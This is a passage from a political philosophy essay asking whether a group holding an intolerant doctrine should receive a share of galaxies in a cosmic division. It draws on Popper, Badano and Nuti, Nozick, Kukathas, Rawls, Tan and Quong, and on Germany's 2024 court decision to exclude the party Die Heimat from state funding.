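The comparison with disease could support very different policies, because societies fight disease with vaccines and clean water as well as quarantine. A separate share would be most like quarantine, which protects people outside but does nothing for those inside. Intolerant doctrines also differ from diseases because people hold them for reasons, and may hold them more firmly when others treat them as an infection.

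Gabriele Badano and Nuti (2024), in *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, try to work out what containment should involve. They define it as stopping views in tension with basic liberal democratic values from gaining any more influence, and they match the response to the danger:

- At any time, the state may use mild measures, such as a school curriculum that teaches liberal values.
- When support for liberal democracy starts to erode, citizens, political parties and local governments should act. Citizens have a "duty of pressure" to try to change the minds of friends, relatives and colleagues.
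- When there is a real threat to liberal institutions, the state may use legal repression, but only if people tried softer measures earlier.

Badano and Nuti give the reason for starting early in a previous article, *Under Pressure*. Suppose a society sets a very high threshold for restricting anyone's rights and then does nothing while an intolerant movement approaches that threshold. The society is letting a situation develop in which it will have to take some people's rights away, even though it seems to respect everyone's rights. If it fully valued equal rights, it would try to avoid reaching that point.

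Someone could object that the threat to use force later already deters the movement. Badano and Nuti answer that such threats may make people more hostile. They cite research on white supremacist groups in the United States whose members began to organise because they felt rejected by the state and mainstream society. People who withdraw into like-minded groups also tend to become more extreme. This evidence supports the earlier worry that refusing a group a share would make it more hostile.

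In *Gabriele Badano and Alasia Nuti*, a review of the book, Kevin Vallier (2025) warns that even soft containment could backfire. People rarely accept that their views are unreasonable. Those who press them may seem bossy or authoritarian, and may wrongly dismiss a fair objection as unreasonable. Vallier compares Badano and Nuti's proposals to the response to COVID-19, when officials silenced discussion of lockdowns and the origins of the virus, and some local governments restricted religious gatherings. He says this strengthened populist movements and damaged trust in public health institutions. Restricting worship is much harsher than arguing with a relative, so the comparison works better against official pressure than against private persuasion, though his warning about mislabelling objections applies to both.

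Badano and Nuti designed the duty of pressure mainly for people who hold illiberal views but don't see themselves as enemies of liberalism. They think most supporters of right-wing populism fit this description. Such people share some political assumptions with their critics, and persuasion can start from those. The tenth group openly believes that its law should bind everyone, so its committed members would be harder to reach, though its less committed members might not be.

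### When a doctrine has a share to itself

*Politicizing Political Liberalism* is about threats inside a country and leaves out war and other international threats. Before dividing the galaxies, the ten groups would be in something like the domestic situation if they lived under common institutions. Afterwards, their situation would be more like the international one, and most of the gentle measures would no longer be available. The nine would have no say over schools in the tenth share, and few of their citizens would have a friend or cousin there.

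The tenth group's leaders could also forbid their people to hear outside arguments, blocking transmissions and turning visitors away. This would meet one of Popper's triggers even if the group attacked nobody. It would also remove both of his reasons for thinking suppression unwise, since outsiders could no longer argue against the doctrine to its followers, and outside opinion would not restrain its leaders.

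Still, a ban on outside argument can't be enough to justify force. The closed sect described earlier bans outside books but wants only to be left alone. A rule against every closed community would punish many groups like it, which are illiberal but not intolerant. Popper's note concerns movements that are already intolerant. A ban on argument makes the case against them stronger, because discussion is then unlikely to weaken their ambition to rule outsiders, but it isn't evidence that they have the means to act on that ambition.

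Distance also makes it harder to know whether the trigger has been met. Messages between galaxies can take millions of years, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a government had banned their messages or just hadn't received them yet.

On the restrained reading of Popper, the nine would have no right to attack a closed, intolerant share that had neither used force nor seriously threatened to. On the stronger reading, its leaders would already have put themselves outside the law by teaching that unbelievers must submit, but by then the nine might have no practical way to enforce that judgment.

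### The case for acting before the division

The strongest argument for early action is that the nine groups may never again be able to act so easily. Before the division, all ten groups are within reach of one another, and the tenth needs the others' consent to get anything. Afterwards, the tenth has the energy and industry of 100 galaxies, and any force sent against it has to cross intergalactic space. If its founders also lock in their values, they won't become friendlier with time.

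Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tenth group will turn aggressive. Restraining it now would do 5 units of harm, counting both the expense to the nine and the wrong done to the group's members. If restraining it only after it turned aggressive would do 20 units of harm, waiting would do 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average, so the nine should wait. But if the division raised the later harm to 200 units, waiting would do 20 units on average, and acting now would be better. In general, if the chance of aggression is *p*, the harm from acting early is *c* and the harm from acting late is *C*, acting early does less harm on average when *c* is less than *pC*.

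Within a country, *C* is often low enough that waiting is sensible, because the police and courts will still be there next year. Popper thought that Europe in the 1930s was different. In his 1962 lecture, he praised Winston Churchill for proposing to stop Hitler while there was still time, and blamed the failure to listen on a mixture of goodness and stupidity. People were generous at the wrong moment because they felt that Germany had suffered unfairly after the First World War. Defenders of early action could make the same criticism of people who would give galaxies to intolerant doctrines for the sake of fairness.

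The figures above are invented, and they assume that early restraint always works. With a 10% chance of aggression, nine out of ten restrained groups would never have attacked anyone. The formula also allows almost any wrong to innocent people if *C* is large enough, which is the kind of trade Rawls rejects. Churchill's proposals concerned a government that was rearming, so they support acting on signs of preparation more than acting on a creed.

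The argument is much more convincing when *c* is small. While the groups still live together, the nine could keep talking to the tenth group's members. They could also write conditions into the division, such as limits on weapons or a guarantee that outside broadcasts may reach every share. The tenth group might accept such terms in exchange for 100 galaxies, but it would have far less reason to accept them once it had the galaxies. Refusing it any share would harm its members much more, and by Badano and Nuti's standard the nine couldn't do that unless they had tried gentler measures. They therefore have a reason to start those measures early, before they have to choose at the division.

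### Would the intolerant accept the same rule?

Under a rule of early suppression, people should stop a dangerous doctrine before its followers grow strong. The holders of the tenth doctrine could accept this rule. They believe that unbelief ruins lives and souls, so they would count the other nine doctrines as dangerous. Once they learned that the holders of those nine followed the same rule, they would have another reason to strike first, because they could expect the others to suppress them.

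People with opposed politics already use Popper in this way. Mounk found writers citing the paradox against Nazis, the populist Alternative for Germany, fundamentalist Islam and Muslim immigrants from Pakistan. *On the Paradox of Tolerance*, a libertarian essay, describes members of the far right who conclude that, if even tolerant people are intolerant, they may persecute whomever they like. The left-wing philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in 1965 that what people call tolerance often serves oppression, and he wanted to withdraw tolerance from right-wing movements. He admitted that no existing government would put his "liberating tolerance" into practice. Anyone who gives a government the power to suppress doctrines early has to consider who will use that power in the future.

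One reply, from the libertarian essay, is that liberals and their enemies use force differently. Liberals try argument, voting and law first, and use force only in defence and with the aim of returning to peace, whereas illiberal groups turn to violence first or nearly first. This is a good defence of force as a last resort but a poor one of early suppression, because liberals who suppress a doctrine before it has threatened anyone lose much of what distinguishes them from illiberal groups.

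A better reply bases the rule on how a group would treat peaceful people rather than on whether its doctrine is false or harmful. The nine could agree that others may restrain any group that would suppress people willing to leave it alone. The tenth group can't consistently accept this rule, because it applies to them and not to the nine, who would leave the tenth group alone if it gave up its ambition to rule them. The tenth group could escape restraint without changing its beliefs about God, but unbelievers could escape the tenth group's law only by converting or submitting.

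This answers the charge that the two sides are acting on the same principle, but they could still misjudge each other. The tenth group's leaders may sincerely believe that the nine are plotting to destroy them. A group that fears suppression may start to arm, and its neighbours will then take this as proof that they were right to fear it. The nine would also be judging their own case, and they would gain 100 galaxies by finding the tenth group guilty.

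The nine could reduce this danger by accepting the same limits on weapons and the same inspections as the tenth group. The tenth group would then lose nothing that the others kept, and a mistake about its intentions would do it little harm. Equal terms would also help reveal the nine's motives, since a group that wanted to restrain only its rivals would have trouble agreeing to them. Withholding the whole share offers no such safeguard, because if the nine were wrong about the tenth group, they would have taken everything from people who were never going to attack them.

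## Separate territories: Nozick, Kukathas and The Law of Peoples

Popper, and Rawls in *A Theory of Justice*, wrote mainly about people who share a country. Other work in political philosophy concerns groups that each have their own territory and laws, which is closer to the ten groups' situation after a division. Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas would let a group run its own affairs as long as it doesn't interfere with outsiders and lets its members leave. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also requires a group to treat its own members decently, which is his main disagreement with them.

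### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick, an American philosopher, argues that a state may do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tries to show that this minimal state would be inspiring. He thinks people differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all, so he proposes a framework in which anyone may start any kind of community and invite others to join, but nobody may force others to join one.

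Nozick arrives at this through a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose people could create inhabited worlds just by imagining them, and the inhabitants could do the same. Anyone who could imagine a better world would leave for it. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and think would last. Everyone in a stable world therefore considers it the best one available. Since people want different things, there will be many such worlds. In real life, communities take the place of worlds, and people found or join them.

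These communities can be very illiberal. They can ban books, restrict sexual behaviour or make everyone share their property, without exempting members who object. Nozick says the framework is libertarian but that perhaps no community within it will choose to be. People may agree to restrictions that a government would have no right to impose on them.

Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading one another, settle disputes that they can't resolve peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He acknowledges that this right raises hard problems. For example, someone may want to leave a community that paid for their education in return for a promise to work there. Children also need to learn that other ways of life exist, even if their parents want to keep this from them. Nozick doesn't try to work out what form the authority should take or how to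 control it. Controlling it would be a serious problem if it had to be strong enough to police ten groups with 100 galaxies each.

### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick distinguishes utopians by what they want for people who don't share their vision:

- Existential utopians want a community of their preferred kind to exist, so that those who wish to live in it can.
- Missionary utopians want everyone to live in that kind of community, but would only use persuasion.
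- Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into it.

Existential utopians get everything they want from the framework. Missionary utopians may not, since other people can turn them down. But they can still support it, because they think it crucial that people adopt their way of life voluntarily, even if they have little enthusiasm for the variety it allows. Imperialistic utopians will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. Nozick observes that they are especially hard to please, because they are satisfied only if some other people are not.

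He also explains how someone might reach the imperialistic position. Suppose one way of life is best for everyone, including corrupt people, but corrupt people would never choose it and nothing can make them less corrupt. Anyone who wants them to have the best life must then impose it on them forever. In reply to a similar argument, Nozick says that its proponents are obviously fallible themselves, so few people will give them the power they ask for. This gives other people a good reason to refuse, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already had power and was certain of being right.

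The holders of the tenth doctrine are imperialistic utopians, because they would impose their law on everyone if they could. They could still have their own community. As Bader points out, Nozick's framework rules out only imperialistic behaviour, though critics have often misread it as outlawing imperialistic communities. The tenth group could teach its children that everyone ought to obey its law, provided it didn't try to make outsiders obey.

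Nozick's distinction between small communities and nations also applies to the tenth group. Members of a small community meet every day and can't avoid seeing behaviour that offends them, and they may own their land jointly. In a nation, people know that others live differently but don't have to see it. Nozick says that even if this knowledge makes someone very unhappy, nobody has harmed them or violated their rights. Unbelievers in another galaxy therefore don't wrong the tenth group by existing, even if their existence upsets the group very much.

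The same distinction limits what the group may do within its own territory. Nozick thinks a nation should let people opt out of many requirements that a commune can insist on, and 100 galaxies are much more like a nation than a commune. So the tenth group's leaders couldn't defend a single strict law for the whole share just by pointing out that Nozick allows strict communities. They would need a further justification, such as joint ownership of the territory by people who had all agreed to the law.

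Bader also points out that the thought experiment considers only whether the people who exist at a given time would rather live elsewhere. If a group killed everyone who was dissatisfied, or brainwashed them into contentment, everyone left could be living in a community they thought ideal. To forbid this, Nozick has to rely on the individual rights he defends earlier in his book, which the holders of the tenth doctrine don't accept. The thought experiment also doesn't establish what property each community should have.

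### Kukathas's archipelago

Kukathas argues in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a free society is less a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities than an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions. He has two main reasons for not policing what associations do internally.

One of Kukathas's concerns is liberty of conscience. A state that enforces any set of values will make some people act against their consciences. According to *The Inviolable Conscience*, a Mises Institute review of his book, Kukathas would let people form even groups that reject freedom and tolerance. Suppose a religious group keeps women at home and out of careers. If the state bans the practice, it violates the consciences of members who want to continue it. Kukathas answers that women who object aren't forced to act against their consciences as long as they can freely leave the group.

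His other reason is peace. Forcing different groups into a common culture leads to conflict, sometimes violent, so it is better for them to put up with one another. Reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) contrasts this view with the philosopher Will Kymlicka's. Kymlicka values toleration because it serves individual autonomy, so he has a reason not to tolerate a group that restricts religious freedom or denies girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle that doesn't depend on whether a group promotes its members' autonomy.

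As Norton explains, Kukathas thinks toleration becomes more than a compromise because people come to accept it as one of the basic norms of social life. A separate share makes this acceptance less likely, just as it makes an intolerant sect less likely to soften in the way Rawls hopes.

Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but argue that freedom to exit doesn't protect it adequately. Distance would make this problem worse, because a dissenter in the tenth share might live millions of light years from the nearest galaxy under another law, and a right to make that journey would be of little use. Bader similarly argues that people who stay in one of Nozick's communities only because moving is too great a burden aren't living in the community they think best.

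Conscience also limits what the tenth group may do to outsiders. If it is wrong for a state to force values on the group, it is wrong for the group to force its values on the other nine. Nozick's framework has a central authority to stop an invasion, but in an archipelago with no such authority the nine might have to organise their own defence.

### Self-governing planets under common rules

Goldstein and Salib imagine isolated, self-governing planets within an interstellar civilisation that resembles an archipelago with some shared law. Large regions have agreed to the basic constitutional rules they need for peaceful relations. Federations belong to wider federations, and the wider a federation is, the less it requires of its members.

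For example, a league of neighbouring planets might require every member to hold free elections. A federation covering the whole galaxy might require only free trade and a right to emigrate, and one covering many galaxies might forbid only attacks on other members. The tenth group could then refuse to join any league that required elections and still belong to the widest federation.

This picture is more liberal than Nozick's framework, in which every community might be illiberal, because markets and democracy govern the civilisation as a whole. Goldstein and Salib defend these institutions mainly by their results, such as correcting mistakes and helping people who disagree reach compromises, whereas Kukathas starts from conscience. The picture is only an illustration, and it leaves open what the members of a federation should do about a powerful neighbour that refuses even the widest rules.

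The tenth group would presumably take part in the negotiations before the division, so it would help write those rules. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*, an essay about Nozick's framework, similarly observes that authoritarians eat at the same restaurants as everyone else and vote. The tenth group would have an interest in weak rules and a weak central authority, and it could find allies among peaceful groups that merely dislike being governed from outside.

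### Decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asks what foreign policy a just liberal society should have. He uses the original position again, but now the parties represent whole peoples and don't know the size, wealth or territory of the people they represent. He argues that liberal peoples would agree to eight fairly traditional principles. Peoples are free, independent and equal, for instance, and must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights.

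He then considers whether any nonliberal societies would accept the same principles. He thinks some would, and calls them decent. Decent societies don't treat their members as free and equal citizens, but they meet two criteria:

- They have no aggressive aims. They pursue their ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means, and if they seek wider influence they respect the independence and liberties of other societies.
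- Their laws secure human rights and impose genuine moral duties, as opposed to mere commands backed by force. Their judges and officials sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves the common good.

Rawls's short list of human rights includes life and subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, personal property, similar treatment of similar cases, and some liberty of conscience, though not necessarily an equal liberty for every religion. A decent society must also allow emigration. It need not give every member a vote, but its members must belong to groups that the government consults, and officials must answer their objections seriously.

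Rawls invents a Muslim country called Kazanistan as an example. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other religions can practise their faith without fear and serve as senior officers in the army. Its rulers have not sought an empire, partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle rather than a military one. Dissent has led to important reforms to women's rights. Rawls doesn't think Kazanistan is perfectly just, but he thinks liberal peoples should tolerate it.

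Rawls uses "toleration" to mean more than leaving a society alone. Liberal peoples must also recognise decent ones as equal members in good standing of what he calls the Society of Peoples, and give them reasons they can accept. Nozick's communities owe one another much less. They may despise each other indefinitely, provided that none invades another.

### Benevolent absolutisms and outlaw states

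Rawls uses the term "benevolent absolutism" for a society that honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. He doesn't count it as well-ordered, so it lacks the standing of a decent people, but it may defend itself against invasion. If one of the ten groups lived under an autocrat who respected human rights and left outsiders alone, the others would have no right to conquer its share, though they could deny it an equal place in their common institutions.

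Outlaw states refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples. Some think advancing their own interests is reason enough to go to war, while others threaten nobody abroad but violate human rights at home. Liberal and decent peoples don't tolerate either kind. Rawls's reasons are partly practical, since outlaw states are dangerous and everyone is safer if they change.

Other peoples can refuse to tolerate an outlaw state without attacking it. Rawls would have them expose its abuses in a common forum, deny it economic assistance and keep it out of beneficial arrangements. They may go to war only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that its expansionist policies seriously endanger them, or in grave cases to protect human rights.

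To illustrate those grave cases, Rawls imagines a society resembling the Aztecs that threatens no law-abiding neighbour but keeps its lower class as slaves and uses some of them for human sacrifice. He would first try to convince its rulers that they can't take part in international cooperation without respecting human rights. If the abuses were egregious and sanctions failed, he would support forceful intervention. Nozick's central authority would have grounds to act too, because the slaves haven't agreed to their condition and can't leave.

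### Does Rawls tolerate too much?

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan thinks that Rawls should not treat decent peoples as equals. He first made this objection in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (Tan 1998), against Rawls's essay "The Law of Peoples", which preceded the book of the same name. He argued that the problem was in political liberalism's idea of toleration itself, not just in how Rawls applied it abroad.

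Rawls presents the toleration of decent peoples as an extension of how liberal societies tolerate nonliberal religions and philosophies at home. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, replies that the analogy fails. A liberal society lets a church preach hierarchy, but it doesn't let the church replace equal citizenship with hierarchy in the law. Decent peoples have done this, so Rawls is tolerating nonliberal politics abroad that he would not tolerate at home.

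Tan is more concerned about dissenters. Rawls requires a decent society to permit dissent, but the society can make people express it through the hierarchy they object to. Women who want to challenge their lower status might have to do so through male heads of household or religious leaders. Rawls asks liberal peoples not to take these women's side officially, though private citizens may. Tan adds that if a hierarchical society has no visible dissent, indoctrination may be the reason.

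He also asks why liberal peoples in the original position would settle for a short list of human rights when they could demand all the rights they honour themselves. Rawls answers that this would assume, before the Law of Peoples had been worked out, that only liberal societies are acceptable. Tan thinks Rawls himself begs the question, because a wish to tolerate decent peoples should not determine which principles the parties choose.

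Tan wants liberal peoples to withhold full membership to affirm justice and encourage reform. He separates judging a society from using force against it, and is not calling for invasions.

Rawls defends his position by appealing to respect among peoples. If liberal peoples refused to recognise a decent people as an equal, they would wound its self-respect, and their contempt would make it bitter. He also thinks that decent societies can reform themselves, as Kazanistan did, and are more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions if others respect them. He judges that maintaining this respect matters more than the lack of liberal justice inside decent societies.

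Maffettone, in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, defends Rawls on another ground. He argues that critics fail to distinguish a state that uses its power to limit differences from one that uses it oppressively. To call a use of power oppressive, a critic needs a standard of justice, and if that standard is liberal, no nonliberal society could meet it.

This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats hierarchy as oppression by definition, but it doesn't answer Tan's example. The women he describes object to their own position, so the complaint doesn't depend on a liberal philosopher's definition. Rawls's claim about resentment is more convincing, because people who feel rejected often become more hostile. His prediction of reform is less certain for a society in another galaxy, where outsiders' respect may reach almost no one but its leaders.

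Tan's proposal would also have larger effects if it were used to allocate galaxies. A society denied full membership of an international body keeps its land and industry, but denying it a share of galaxies could leave its members with nothing. Tan argues only for withholding recognition, so a person could accept his view of decent peoples and still give them a share.

### Where the tenth doctrine fits

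Rawls's classification of the tenth group depends on whether its ambition is real or only ceremonial, and on how it treats its own members. The original example specified neither. The table compares the group with two from earlier examples.

| Group | Nozick and Kukathas | Rawls | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A closed sect that wants only to be left alone** | Leave it alone if its members can leave | An equal if it meets both criteria for decency | Not an equal unless it becomes liberal |
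| **A free republic that would conquer its neighbours** | Let it govern itself, but stop any attack | An outlaw state if it regards its own interests as reason enough for war | Also an outlaw |
| **The tenth group, if it still means to rule everyone** | Let it govern itself, but stop any attack | Not decent, and an outlaw if it would go to war for its doctrine | Also an outlaw |
| **The tenth group, if its ambition is only ceremonial** | Leave it alone if its members can leave | An equal if it also treats its members decently | Not an equal unless it becomes liberal |

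Nozick judges the tenth group by what it does to outsiders, while Rawls also considers its aims. If it still intended to rule the other nine but had never attacked them, Nozick would not object to it, but Rawls would deny it equal standing. Rawls would not let the nine attack it for its aims alone, however, so under either view they could not interfere with its share unless it became dangerous or, for Rawls, committed grave abuses at home.

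Rawls doesn't expect to persuade people who hold an intolerant doctrine. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that political liberalism doesn't engage people who see politics as "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth". Political liberalism requires people to justify laws with reasons that others could accept as free and equal citizens. He gives the example of Michael Servetus, who could understand John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn him at the stake but could not reasonably have been expected to accept them.

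Like Kazanistan, the tenth group could become acceptable to Rawls while still believing that its religion is true for everyone. Its theologians might conclude, for instance, that the duty to bring the universe under divine law is a duty of self-discipline, or that believers may fulfil it only by setting an example.

### Can a share satisfy an intolerant doctrine?

Suppose the tenth group receives its 100 galaxies and keeps its ambition. It could live in exactly the community it thinks best and still want the rest of the universe to be different. Bader distinguishes between these two kinds of preference, those about people's own community and those about everyone else's. All ten groups can have the communities they want at the same time, but if two groups each want to rule the other, at least one of them must be disappointed.

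Bader discusses a critic who objects that the minimal state forces its own ideals on communities that don't share them. Bader accepts that every overall framework disappoints people who would prefer another. He argues that the minimal state is special because it leaves room to satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, which is the most that any framework could in principle do for everyone.

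A simple model shows how fully the tenth group's wishes would be met. Suppose the universe is divided into ten equal territories, and a group gains *a* points if its own territory follows its law and *b* points for each other territory that does. If only its own territory follows its law, it scores *a* out of a possible *a* + 9*b*. A tolerant group doesn't want to rule the others, so its *b* is zero and it gets everything it wants. An intolerant group that cares equally about every territory has *a* = *b*, so it gets a tenth of what it wants.

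If all ten groups were intolerant in this way, with *a* and *b* both equal to 1, dividing the universe would produce no overall gain. Each territory can follow only one law and so pleases only one group. The groups would score 10 points in total whether each ruled one territory or a single conqueror ruled all ten. Tolerant groups benefit from a division because they want different things, but intolerant groups all want to rule everywhere.

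They might still prefer a division to a war. Suppose a group has a chance *p* of winning a war and ruling everything, it gets nothing if it loses, and fighting reduces its payoff by *k* points either way. War is then worth *p*(*a* + 9*b*) − *k* on average, and peace is worth *a*. With a 10% chance of winning, an intolerant group with *a* and *b* equal to 1 can expect 1 − *k* from war and 1 from peace, so peace is better if *k* is above zero. With a 30% chance it can expect 3 − *k* from war, so it will prefer peace only if *k* is more than 2. A tolerant group with a 30% chance can expect only 0.3 − *k* from war, so it has no reason to attack.

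Rawls uses a distinction from the French political thinker Raymond Aron that fits this result. Peace may rest on satisfaction, on power or on impotence. In a peace by satisfaction, no society wants to gain territory, rule other populations or expand to spread its institutions. Rawls thinks liberal peoples can live in such a peace because they have no state religion to impose and their self-respect doesn't depend on being superior to anyone. Aron adds that the peace will last only if it includes every society, since one strong state bent on expansion is enough to restart the competition for power. If the tenth group still meant to rule everyone, its peace with the other nine would rest on power or impotence, however fair the division was.

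The model treats all intolerant groups as caring about the whole universe in the same way, but a border would affect them differently depending on why they object to other people's lives. Some mainly can't bear to witness what they think is wrong, such as neighbours working on a holy day. Distance could satisfy them almost completely. Others believe they have a duty to bring unbelievers under their law. If they couldn't reach the unbelievers, their teachers could decide that the duty had lapsed, since nobody has to do the impossible, or that believers must keep looking for a way across. People who see unbelief anywhere as an evil to be ended are the hardest to satisfy, because they would still object to people they could never meet.

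An unsatisfied group isn't necessarily dangerous, though. Missionary utopians are also disappointed as long as anyone disagrees with them, but they don't threaten anyone with force. Even an imperialistic group has some reason to accept the framework, because its way of life would do worse under anyone else's utopia. If a rival intolerant doctrine conquered everything, the tenth group would get nothing, so its own share is a good second best as long as it expects to lose a war.

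The nine could try to satisfy the tenth group with a larger share, but this might give it more reason to fight. A second territory would raise its peacetime score from 1 to 2. If the extra resources also raised its chance of winning a war from 10% to 30%, its expected score from fighting, before subtracting the war's losses, would rise from 1 to 3.

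## Does toleration include a claim to resources

Rawls and Popper mostly discuss whether to leave intolerant people free to worship, speak and organise. A share of galaxies would also give them energy and materials. Someone can tolerate a neighbour's religion without paying for his church. Are the nine groups being intolerant if they let the tenth preach as it likes but keep all 1,000 galaxies for themselves?

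### Toleration as restraint

Common definitions of toleration suggest that it doesn't include a claim to resources. In *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, McKinnon (2013) defines toleration by a state as restraint towards citizens whose practices it opposes but who aren't violating anyone's liberal rights. She discusses help separately, under Rawls's idea of neutrality. A neutral state gives people equal opportunities to pursue their own ideas of a good life and equal help in using those opportunities, which may mean no help for anyone. It owes this only to people whose ideas of a good life are compatible with justice.

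McKinnon's example is an imaginary country called Liberalia, where an earlier regime made men wear bowler hats for religious reasons. "Milliners" want that law back, and "secularists" want to ban the hats. Some of them campaign lawfully but would oppress others if they had the power. McKinnon thinks the state should oppose their influence, for example by teaching children that leaving a religion isn't a crime, but must let them speak and recruit. By her definitions, the state could refuse to pay for the milliners' campaign and still tolerate them.

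The nine could say the same about galaxies. But in Liberalia, a milliner's opinions don't make him poor. The country distributes economic resources to make its worst-off citizens as well off as possible, and he counts as a citizen. He has the same access to schools and professions as everyone else. If the tenth group had no galaxies, its members would be much worse off than he is.

### Quong on rights and their uses

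Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher in Rawls's tradition, offers a deeper argument for refusing resources to intolerant people in "The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens" (2004) and again in his book *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). He calls citizens unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, and that free people will always disagree reasonably about religion and how to live. As Pennanen explains, Quong also includes people who accept these ideas but let their other aims override them. Committed holders of the tenth doctrine are unreasonable in this sense because they would deny unbelievers equal liberty.

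In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong says he thinks a state doesn't have to justify its basic rules to people who hold intolerant doctrines, because nobody can justify liberal principles to people who reject the ideas those principles start from. He treats their rights as a separate question, and thinks they have the same rights as other citizens.

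The political theorist Matt Sleat illustrates the first answer with a cake. People deciding how to divide it fairly should ignore the wishes of anyone who wants all of it. Sleat doubts that this explains why a state may force its rules on those who reject them. But the example also fits Quong's second answer, since the person who wants the whole cake still gets a slice. Similarly, the tenth group's wish to rule the universe shouldn't affect how the ten groups divide it, but that wish is no reason to leave the group's members out of the division.

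Quong then distinguishes holding a right from being entitled to use it for any purpose. He argues that liberal rights exist to uphold fair cooperation between free and equal people. In his view, whether such a right protects an act depends on whether the act is consistent with that ideal, so it doesn't protect acts that aim to overturn the ideal. For example, neo-Nazis have freedom of speech like everyone else, but Quong thinks they have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. He compares such a march to stealing people's property on the grounds that their interests don't matter.

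Quong accepts the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that there can be a right to do wrong. For example, a rich man who spends everything on himself may be acting badly, but he isn't denying that other people are his equals.

The argument covers resources as well as speech. According to Pennanen, Quong holds that the rights and benefits of citizenship exist to help people pursue only those ideas of a good life that are compatible with free and equal citizenship. A member of the tenth group could therefore have the same claim to an income as anyone else, but no right to spend it on an army to conquer others.

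However, Quong's argument supports the nine less than they might want. He says there are strong practical reasons to be wary of letting a state use its power against minorities, even where no right protects an act. He also recognises that people often have mixed aims. Parents who choose an illiberal religious school have some reasonable interests in doing so, and the state has to weigh these before it interferes. The neo-Nazi march serves few such interests, if any. The tenth group's use of its galaxies would be more like the parents' choice of school, because its members would need homes, hospitals and places of worship. If they planned to spend a fifth of their resources on conquest, Quong's argument would count against that fifth and leave them a claim to the rest.

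Pennanen finds part of the argument almost empty. Quong defines unreasonable activities as inconsistent with the ideal behind liberal rights, and then concludes that those rights don't protect them. Anyone who disputes the definition has little reason to accept the conclusion. Pennanen thinks that, in practice, Quong's case for restricting people depends on how much of a threat they are. Quong himself thinks reclusive communities such as the Amish don't threaten the wider order, and that politically active groups will need containment more often. But the Amish are harmless partly because they are few and have little power, and a reclusive group with 100 galaxies would have a great deal of power.

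### Germany's 2024 funding decision

German law separates a political party's freedom from its public funding. On 23 January 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously excluded Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), a far-right party formerly called the NPD, from state funding for six years. The court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) explains that the party wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state based on an ethnic "people's community", and would have denied equal political participation to anyone outside that community, whatever their nationality.

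The same court had refused to ban the party in 2017 because it was too weak to have a prospect of success. According to a research note from the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2024), a state parliament, the court hinted at the time that lawmakers could introduce milder sanctions. They amended the constitution that July. The government and both houses of parliament applied for the exclusion in 2019, and the Reuters reporters Knapp and Chambers call the ruling the first of its kind.

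The new provision, Article 21(3), covers any party that is "oriented towards" weakening or ending the country's free democratic order, or towards endangering the state's survival. The court can judge this from the party's aims or from the behaviour of its adherents. But the party must take significant, planned action against the democratic order, not just profess its aims.

Article 21(2) sets nearly the same conditions for a ban, but a party must "seek" these results and there must be specific and significant signs that it could succeed. A party can lose funding whatever its chance of success. Die Heimat had 3,199 members at the end of 2020, won 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election and held no seats in any federal or state parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court still found that its nationwide organisation, election campaigns, recruitment on social media and links with other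 extremists showed planned action.

The decision cost the party little at first. It had already lost its subsidies because too few people voted for it, although DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* (2024) reports that the ruling ended its tax relief. The same measure could matter much more to a large party. According to *Verfassungsrechtler* (2026), a German news report from October, the constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers thinks the state should examine whether it can cut the Alternative for Germany's subsidies before seeking a ban on the party.

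The nine could cite this decision as an example of a democracy leaving an intolerant group free to campaign while refusing it money. But the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the exclusion departs from the equal treatment of parties. It allowed the exclusion because it held that the principle of democracy guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect basic democratic principles. So the state couldn't withhold the money at will. It had to justify doing so before a court that gained nothing from the outcome, whereas the nine would be judges in their own case.

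The exclusion also applies to an organisation rather than to its members. A member of Die Heimat doesn't lose a vote, a salary or a pension when the party loses its funding, and the party remains legal. Refusing the tenth group any galaxies would deprive individuals, including children, and nothing in the German decision supports that.

### Why galaxies are not a subsidy

German parties receive public money that comes from taxpayers, but nobody made the 1,000 galaxies, and none of the ten groups owns any before the division. If nine groups refuse the tenth a portion, they are withholding galaxies they don't own.

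To deny the tenth group a share, the other nine groups would also have to interfere with it. A state can refuse a party money by not sending it, but if a ship from the tenth group sets out for an empty galaxy, the nine must turn the ship around or threaten its crew. A rule of non-interference therefore seems to favour the tenth group.

The nine could correctly answer that all property involves keeping people out, but this doesn't show that they are entitled to the tenth group's portion. After a fair division, they would still turn back ships that tried to settle in their own galaxies. Nobody would call that intolerant, but the example assumes that they are entitled to those galaxies.

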